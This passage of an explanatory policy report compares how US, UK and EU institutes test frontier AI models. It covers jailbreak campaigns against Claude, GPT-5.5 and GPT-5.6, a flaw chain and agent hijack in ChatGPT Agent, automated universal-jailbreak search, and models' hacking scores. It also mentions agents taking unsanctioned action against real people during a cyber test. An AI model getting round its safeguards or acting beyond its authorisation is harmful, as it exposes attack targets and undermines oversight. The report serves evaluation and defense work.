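| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best that people have managed | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Private software engineering tasks | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
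| Biology research questions | US | Mostly well below human experts, better with specialist tools | Similar to the best comparison models, better with specialist tools |
| Biology | UK | Findings withheld | Findings withheld |
| Jailbreaks | Both | Safeguards failed in most US tests and routinely in UK ones | Outside the joint test |

The hacking results for o1 are the best argument for duplicating tests, because an official who had seen only one country's results could have badly misjudged the model. In the American tests, o1 was ten percentage points ahead of every comparison model. In the British tests, it was ten points behind the best comparison model. Both results can be right, because the two sets of challenges measured different skills. The American set included cryptography problems, and o1 solved three that no other model had solved.

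Scores also depend heavily on how the testers set up the model. The institutes compared o1 with the same four models that AISI had scored in the autumn. None of the four got above 36 per cent on the apprentice-level tasks then, but the best reached 46 per cent in December. The most likely explanation is a change in the testing software, although with so few tasks, luck could account for part of the difference. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools, and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. OpenAI's finished product might have done better.

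The two institutes brought different strengths. AISI had its own private hacking challenges and jailbreaks, so developers could hardly have trained their models on them. The American institute relied more on public tests, which other people can repeat. For o1, it also had help from hacking specialists at the NSA and CISA and biology specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

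Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards, and the US institute did it with jailbreaks that were already public. Both tested only the safeguards built into the model, so the result doesn't show whether account monitoring would have caught a real attacker. It is also weak evidence of how much effort better safeguards would withstand, because the US institute didn't have to invent its jailbreaks. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. Releasing it was defensible because it could solve only about a third of apprentice-level hacking tasks, but the same decision would be much harder to defend for the network-intrusion model.

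US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat their test results as a sign that the model was safe or unsafe to release. They expected users to find better ways around the safeguards than the testers had found in a limited time, and planned longer tests after release.

#### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The two institutes had no power to delay the release of the weights, but they could tell defenders about the model's cyber capabilities a few days before anyone could download it.

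The assessment covered only hacking, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the most capable closed models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

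The other test was "The Last Ones", an imitation company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest closed models.

That gap matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and anyone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as their computers allow. However, ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and the imitation network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and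 the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it access to them.

In 2024 the institutes labelled each result as British or American, but for Kimi K3 they published everything under both names. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* credits CAISI with the comparison of American and Chinese models over time. AISI planned to run its own tests once the weights were released, on the same basis as its tests of other open models. Publishing jointly gives a finding more authority, but readers can no longer tell whether two teams reached it independently or one team ran the test and the other agreed with it.

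### What the International Network has agreed

The EU's AI Office took no part in these joint tests. The three governments work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its purpose narrowed when it was renamed, and AISI describes the network's work as strengthening the science behind evaluation.

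The Network's members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, and completed a full best-practice document when they met in Seoul in July. The Network (NAAIMES, 2026) wrote the document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the voluntary American draft on automated benchmarks, so an American text has shaped guidance that the EU and the UK have also accepted.

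AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice under four headings. They are easiest to follow with the network-intrusion model in mind.

- **Objectives.** Evaluators should define what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark. "Can this model help an amateur break into a small firm?" calls for different tasks from "Is this model better at hacking than last year's?"
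- **Comparability.** They should pay attention to the settings under which the model produced its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a jump from 36 to 46 per cent comes from the model or from the test.
- **Elicitation.** They should work in rounds, improving the prompts and tools until the score reflects what the model can do at the task in question.
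- **Running the test.** They should keep suitable logs and look for bugs. The institutes did this with Claude in 2024. They practised on a separate set of tasks, repaired the faults they found and only then ran the full tests, and they still discovered a few bugs at the end.

This is sound advice, and a careful laboratory would do much of it anyway. It is useful mainly because it gets ten governments to describe good practice in the same terms, so that evaluators in Singapore and London can compare results.

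The document leaves out attacks on safeguards, so it gives no agreed method for attacking a filter and no figure for how long an attack should last. Several members have published their own views on the unsettled questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product instead of the model alone, which matters for a company whose main defence is account monitoring. France's institute recommended that evaluators who are short of time start with the decision their test will inform, run light tests first, and test further only where those find something.

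Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but to withhold dangerous data and the details of jailbreaks. The AI Office's safety unit contributed to the series that includes this advice, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED). The members plan to address the testing of agents next.

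Member governments, evaluators and developers are all free to ignore the document. It could still gain some indirect force in the EU, where Article 55 requires developers to use protocols that reflect the state of the art. A developer would struggle to argue that it met this requirement if its capability tests fell well short of guidance that the EU had helped to write.

### The dispute over who tests first

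The Network's members can agree on how to run a test and still disagree about who gets the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to AISI, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week. Both companies had signed memoranda with the UK government that included commitments to work with AISI.

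The White House's request that American testing come first became public on 24 September and seemed to explain the omission. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

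How each company responded is less certain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House's instruction had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had released the model about three weeks before the request became public. Officials may have contacted the company much earlier. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned coordinating with the US government to widen access to foreign partners, and the official who spoke to Politico said it was policy for the US to test every new frontier model first. Butcher's account is therefore plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it and declined to comment to Politico.

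OpenAI also declined to comment. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld one. The public evidence shows that Anthropic withheld one model, but not whether OpenAI withheld any.

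Butcher also relayed the Telegraph's report that the US government dropped the request in October because Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had lobbied privately against it. According to the Telegraph, AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times said representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, so the reversal is known only from one newspaper's reporting.

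#### The case for American testing first

Washington had a serious reason for its request. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations, each additional organisation that holds a copy is another place it could leak from before anyone has repaired those flaws. Agents had also just taken unsanctioned action against real people during one of AISI's cyber tests, which would have made it harder for the British to argue that their testing carried no risk.

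But testing in sequence leaves the later tester less time, as the timeline of the network-intrusion model shows. If both governments start on 30 January, AISI has 91 days before the public release. If it has to wait until the American review ends on 1 March, it has 61. If the developer had planned a public release on 1 March, AISI would have had no time at all. The US would lose too, because AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and reports the flaws it finds to the American companies that can fix them. Testing in parallel, under security conditions that both governments had agreed, would have met most of Washington's concern with much smaller drawbacks.

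#### Two kinds of goodwill

The dispute was part of a wider pattern. In June an export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release, although OpenAI's executives said the voluntary framework for such reviews did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". By July the administration was dictating which companies could have early access to new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

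Developers have good reasons to grant a request from a government that can block their exports, even when no law requires them to. British testing therefore depends on the goodwill of both the developer and its home government. The memoranda with the British government offered little protection once the home government's goodwill was missing. But goodwill also allowed a British minister to regain access by asking for it, apparently within weeks, which is faster than any court would have been.

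The EU is less exposed to this kind of request. A developer that sold a model in Europe while withholding its evidence from the AI Office would be breaking the law, so complying with Washington would mean risking a fine or giving up the European market. But the EU is entitled to the full report only once the model is on that market, so an export ban that prevented the sale would also keep the report from the AI Office.

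### Where the systems agree and where they don't

The three governments agree most closely on method. All want testers to measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards reduced or switched off, to give the model tools and let it work as an agent, and to compare it with earlier models. The UK recommended testing without full safeguards in 2023, the EU's Code provides for it, and the institutes did it with the American models they compared with Kimi K3. The governments also agree that the most urgent subjects are hacking and chemical and biological weapons. A good capability test in one of these areas should satisfy experts in London, Brussels and Washington, however each government uses the results.

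Their differences in legal force and secrecy limit what they can do with that agreement. The EU can demand a developer's evidence but keeps most of it confidential. AISI publishes many of its methods and findings, with exceptions such as its biology results from 2024. The American agencies have classified the threshold, so the other two governments can't check whether a model below it would also count as low-risk by their own standards. They would have to repeat the test or take the result on trust.

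The three systems also differ in how many risks they cover. A developer that had done only what the US federal government asks would have strong evidence on hacking and perhaps on weapons, but little on the manipulation of large populations, which the EU's Code requires it to assess. In the UK, AISI studies persuasion and loss of control, but no British rule requires developers to test for either.

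Agreement is hardest to reach on safeguards, because a jailbreak test needs a list of requests that the model should refuse. In their joint work on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI noted that judgements of what is harmful are often subjective and differ between jurisdictions, including the US and UK. Every jurisdiction's list would include requests for instructions on breaking into a hospital's network. A European list might also include a request for a thousand political messages, each tailored to one voter's fears, while an American list might not. The same model could then pass in one place and fail in the other, even if both tests were carried out correctly.

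## How much attack effort safeguards should withstand before release

Even if governments agreed on which requests a model should refuse, they would still have to decide how long its safeguards must hold and against whom. The answer depends on the attacker they assume, because the red team needs at least as much skill, time, money and access as that attacker.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines one such attacker, a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on a serious attempt to cause large-scale harm. The table applies that definition to the network-intrusion model and adds an invented criminal group for comparison.

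| | Novice | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little or no hacking experience | Five experienced hackers |
| Time | A few weeks | Six months |
| Money | Under $30,000 | $1 million |
| Access | A few paid accounts | Hundreds of accounts, some stolen from businesses |
| A matching test | Skilled contractors for several weeks, with $30,000 to spend on tools and on jailbreaks that criminals sell | A larger team for several months, with custom attack software and stolen logins |

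Safeguards that withstood a novice attacker might fail within a day against a criminal group. The developer could still truthfully report that the safeguards had passed, as long as it specified that the attacker in the test was a novice.

Testers often have better access than any real attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes giving outside red teams the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and live feedback on how the filters labelled each attempt. An hour of testing with this access is equivalent to more than an hour of attacking without it, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much more. A developer could estimate the difference by giving two equally skilled teams the same task and only one of them inside access.

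The attackers a developer plans for also determine which jailbreaks matter. According to OpenAI, a model gives meaningful help with hacking only over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needed a new trick for each one would soon find the effort too great. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which can be reused across exchanges. It wants to deny extra help to mid-tier states and organised criminals planning catastrophic attacks, and to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking weakly defended targets in bulk. Its public account of these attackers doesn't include the hours or budgets they are assumed to have, so outsiders can't check whether the testing reflected those resources.

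### What 1,000 hours without a break can prove

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that testers attack the network-intrusion model for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. Assume that breaks arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that success in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance of finding none is then e^(−1000λ). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which testers would be lucky enough to find nothing only 5 per cent of the time:

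e^(−1000λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 1000 ≈ 0.003 breaks per hour.

If outsiders of equal skill spend 10,000 hours on the released model, they could find up to 10,000 × 0.003 = 30 breaks on average. The true figure may be zero, but the test can't rule out 30. For a popular product, 10,000 hours is not much, since it takes only 1,000 users spending ten hours each. The criminal group alone would have about 4,800 working hours, enough for about 14 breaks at the same rate.

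More testing lowers the bound, but slowly. Testers would need about 30,000 hours without a success, or 15 years of full-time work for one person, to bring the expected number of breaks in those 10,000 hours below one. An average of one break still leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take roughly 584,000 hours without a success, or about 290 years of work. No plausible red team could show through testing hours alone that nobody will find a universal jailbreak.

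Real attacks also differ from the assumptions behind this sum, mostly in ways that make it too optimistic:

- **Better attackers.** If outsiders find breaks three times as fast as the testers did, the ceiling rises from 30 to 90. Testers also run out of ideas, so their last 200 hours may add much less than their first 200, while outsiders arrive with different ideas.
- **Automation.** Hours of human work mean little once software does the searching. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. The novice's entire budget would buy about a fiftieth as much, but the criminal group could afford 500,000 hours.
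- **Shared jailbreaks.** The sum counts discoveries, while the damage depends on how many people use them. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next thousand attackers need minutes to copy it.

Some differences favour the developer, which can ban accounts before attackers finish, fix the breaks it learns about, and give its own testers information that outsiders lack. The figure of 30 is therefore a limit on what the test proves, not a forecast.

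The launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to this example. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported Anthropic's statement that outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Within days of release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards using several AI agents working together. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and a newer version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The bug bounty result doesn't show who was right about Pliny's attack, and the dispute would have been easier to settle if Anthropic had published beforehand exactly what would count as a break.

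### From ten minutes to several hours

The best public measurements of attack time come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. To test safeguards, AISI's staff posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that violated the developer's policies. They found universal jailbreaks for every system tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

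AISI also compared two leading models released six months apart. Each model's developer had trained it to refuse a set of biological requests, and AISI timed how long an expert took to find one attack that made the model comply with most of them. The older model took ten minutes because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

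That is a large improvement for six months, which AISI attributes to extra layers of safeguards and faster repairs. But the comparison covers only two models and one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. AISI measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or usable by a novice. Seven hours is also only one working day. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack, but a novice may be able to buy or copy an expert's.

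However, AISI's report also showed that some recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and models that resisted biological requests for hours were often much easier to break on other subjects. AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much effort companies had put into their defences. A developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak than the last one. In a public attack contest, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097).

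The 2026 tests focused on hacking. The table lists their results alongside the earlier ones, but the tests differ too much in subject and access to show a simple trend.

| Model | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model in AISI's comparison | Biology | 10 minutes | The expert used a public weakness |
| Newer model in AISI's comparison | Biology | Over 7 hours | The expert had to develop a new attack |
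| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Hacking | 6 hours | OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Hacking | Often within hours | Testers had inside access over several rounds |

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI said its launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had verified, but it released the model without confirmation that the updates had stopped AISI's jailbreak.

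OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 harder than any earlier release. Besides the automated search, four private red teams worked on the model for more than a month. OpenAI also tried its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its hacking ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks, then on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

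That zero applies to one attack. In every round of its own testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, including some that kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch, and reported that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI accepted that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, so it didn't require their absence for release and aimed instead to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". AISI's testers often needed only hours to find one, but they could see far more of the defences than a criminal could and didn't have to hide.

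OpenAI reported in September that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with 20 independent attempts on Astra would still have about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, so OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone and also uses filters and account checks. But AISI showed in February 2026 that automated attacks can defeat even leading filters.

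### What government testers got companies to fix

Measuring how long it takes to jailbreak a model is most useful if the developer then makes the next attack harder. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described what British and American government testers had found in their products and what the companies had changed as a result.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the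 full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Other campaigns accounted for over 5,000 hours of testing.

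Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check its models' inputs and outputs. CAISI and AISI attacked several versions, including those protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The table lists the main findings other than the simple tricks described earlier.

| System | What the testers found | What the company did |
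|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | A chain of flaws that gave an attacker control of the session | Fixed it within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Universal jailbreaks against the monitors | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against those jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Product settings that let harmful text in or out unchecked | Corrected the settings |
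| Anthropic's filters | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Anthropic's filters | An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Began using the result to improve the filters |

Anthropic's redesign is the best evidence that the effort was worthwhile. The company could have blocked only the one jailbreak and reported the problem solved, but that would have left the underlying weakness open to other attackers.

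By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Flags are therefore a useful measure of effort alongside hours, since a seven-hour attack is much less dangerous if it sets off 200 flags than if it sets off none.

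Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to describe and did not say how many weaknesses remained. The AI Security Institute endorsed the accounts at the time and said its evaluations had benefited from the non-public tools and safeguard details.

### Turning attack hours into an estimate of harm

If a red team reports that breaking the network-intrusion model's safeguards takes 40 hours, an official still has to decide whether that is enough. One way to decide is to convert the red team's effort into expected harm, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, AISI's worked example of May 2025.

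The method applies once a model has dangerous skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise separates arguing that a model is too weak to be misused from arguing that safeguards will prevent misuse of a capable model.

In the example, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red teamer then tries to get the model to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer plots how many requests each red teamer has got answered against the time they spent evading safeguards. Frequent bans would slow the red teamers down and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds the delay that each ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get round the identity checks.

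Clymer and colleagues then estimate the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how long attackers keep going before they give up, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time the red team measured. The attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and more attackers will have given up by then.

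As an invented example, suppose 100 novices a year try to break into company networks, and half give up after 30 days and half after 60. With the unguarded model, their chance of success rises steadily to 10 per cent after 30 days and 20 per cent after 60. Without any model, it rises to 1 and 2 per cent. The novices would therefore carry out an average of 15 successful attacks a year with the unguarded model, compared with 1.5 without any model.

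Suppose the red team finds that a novice must spend two days evading safeguards for each day of useful work. A novice who gives up after 30 days has then done only ten days' useful work, and one who lasts 60 days has done 20. Their chances of success fall to about 3.3 and 6.7 per cent, which gives five successful attacks a year, 3.5 more than with no model. If evasion actually takes only one day for each day of useful work, there would be 7.5 successful attacks a year, six more than with no model. With a limit of four extra attacks a year, the developer could release the model if evasion takes two days but not if it takes one, so an error of one day in the red team's result would reverse the decision.

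#### Testing the premises

The case depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire testers with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them more for success, and exclude anyone with shares in the developer. Testers could word requests freely, tackle the easiest ones first, and buy jailbreaks on the black market. These conditions are demanding but practical, and they test the safeguards harder than a novice attacker would.

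The other premises suit a slow biological project much better than hacking. One is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. But the imitation company network that AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3 would take a human expert about 20 hours, and several models have completed it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests or a few days are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave such threats to future work. Their example also covers only novices, so the developer of the network-intrusion model would need a separate case for organised criminals.

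The formula also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't when attackers share jailbreaks. To deal with this, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The simulation assumes the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, but publicity would probably attract many. The promised response also requires the developer to restrict access, so it wouldn't work for models with published weights.

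Most of the inputs come from expert judgement, because nobody has good data on how many people will attempt a rare kind of attack or how soon they will give up. Clymer and colleagues describe their formula as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious values. The formula is still an improvement on a number of hours alone, because a critic can change one assumption and see whether the decision changes. A developer should publish the range of estimates that different assumptions produce, instead of a single estimate.

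### A fixed number, a matched attacker or testing that never stops

Governments could use this evidence to set a target in several ways. The simplest is a fixed minimum, such as 1,000 hours of expert attack before every release. An auditor could check it easily, and a company in a hurry couldn't negotiate it down. But 1,000 hours by ten people repeating old attacks would count the same as 1,000 hours by the team that forced Anthropic's redesign. The minimum would also become outdated as automation improved, and it would require as much testing for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

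Matching the target to the threat avoids that waste. Safety cases take this approach, and the EU's Code of Practice takes a similar one by tying the testing of safeguards to how heavily a developer relies on them. Anthropic and partners in its Glasswing security programme have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would help distinguish minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Setting the target far above the real threat also has drawbacks. Anthropic said its newer filter for Fable 5 flagged harmless coding requests more often.

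How long safeguards need to last can also depend on the threat. AISI argues that strong safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes cheap and widespread. For hacking, that buffer would last roughly four to seven months, the time open models take to catch up. The weakness of matching the target to the threat, as the EU's Code and AISI's principles do, is that the developer chooses which attacker the safeguards must withstand.

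OpenAI and Anthropic put more weight on continuous testing. OpenAI argues that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than a single evaluation before release, and Anthropic found that testers who knew its systems well discovered more complex weaknesses. The testing of GPT-5.6 supports this view, since each round found something new. But continuous testing can't undo harm done before testers find the problem, and a company could use the promise of later tests to justify weak testing before launch.

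Testing against a matched attacker is the best basis for deciding whether to release a model, provided that the developer can't choose the weakest plausible attacker. A minimum number of testing hours is a useful floor, and continuous testing is necessary to keep the result valid. The developer should also test against the attacker it expects just before the next full test, rather than the one it faces on launch day. In 2025, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. If attackers' effective strength grew at the same rate and the developer ran a full retest every six months, the safeguards would need to withstand an attack about 1.7 times as strong as today's (2^(6/8)). If the doubling time fell to four months, the figure would be 2.8.

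Developers cannot force users of an open-weight model to switch to a later version. If the model would remain useful to criminals for two years, its safeguards would have to withstand eight times today's attack effort, even at the slower rate. Built-in refusals are unlikely to meet that target because fine-tuning can remove them, so further jailbreak testing would add little to the case for releasing such a model.

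## How hard testers must push to learn what a model can do

Underestimating a model in a capability test is more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer that wrongly believes its model cannot hack well may test the safeguards lightly or publish the weights, and then discover its error through an incident.

### Rare successes and short tests

Suppose the network-intrusion model completes its attack in 2 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A tester who makes only five has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.98⁵).

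AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. That is enough to compare models across the whole set, but far too few to show that a model can't do a particular task. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a model that fails all five attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 45 per cent. Ten failures out of ten would lower that limit to 26 per cent, and testers would need 149 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

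Attackers can afford that many attempts. AISI put the cost of one long run against an imitation network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Even at the higher price, 100 runs cost $8,500, well within the $30,000 available to the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

The 87 per cent figure is too high if the attempts aren't independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail the hundredth time for the same reason as the first. A 2 per cent average over 50 tasks might come from one task that the model always solves and 49 that it never solves. In a real attack, a clumsy attempt may also alert the victim. But a criminal could make one attempt on each of 100 similar companies, with the same chance of at least one success, and each company would see the intruder only once.

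### What a larger computing budget reveals

Testers can also stop each attempt too early. An AI agent uses tokens as it reads files, reasons and writes commands, and testers usually cap the total to keep costs down. The cap also limits test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Until late 2025, these caps made little difference to hacking results. Most agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mainly made their failed attempts longer.

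AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, showed that this had changed. Working with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private tasks and gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the budgets typical in the field.

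AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that longer tasks in hacking and software engineering take more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the most dangerous. No model completed "The Last Ones", the imitation company network that AISI and CAISI later used for Kimi K3, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million could have run the attack a thousand times without seeing it succeed.

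Larger token budgets also change the apparent pace of progress. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task in AISI's set in May took an expert 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends a fitted curve beyond any task the models had attempted.

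Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder read AISI's chart as showing the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Using the midpoint of each range, an official who planned to retest in six months would expect the horizon to grow about fivefold on the low-budget trend and more than sixteenfold on the high-budget trend. The models are the same in both cases, so part of the apparent rate of AI progress depends on the budget testers chose.

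More computing doesn't help on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside hacking, with larger computing budgets than testers normally allow. The table shows the average gain.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
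| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger budgets made little difference on the two software tests, partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, because its budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

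Feedback probably explains some of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it wasn't. An agent trying to break into a server gets this feedback immediately, because the break-in either works or fails. Someone using a model to plan a biological experiment may wait weeks for a result. Large budgets are therefore essential in hacking tests, but may matter less in biology.

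### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI's early hacking tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. These challenges are easy to repeat and grade, but each one tests a narrow skill, while a real attack requires combining several.

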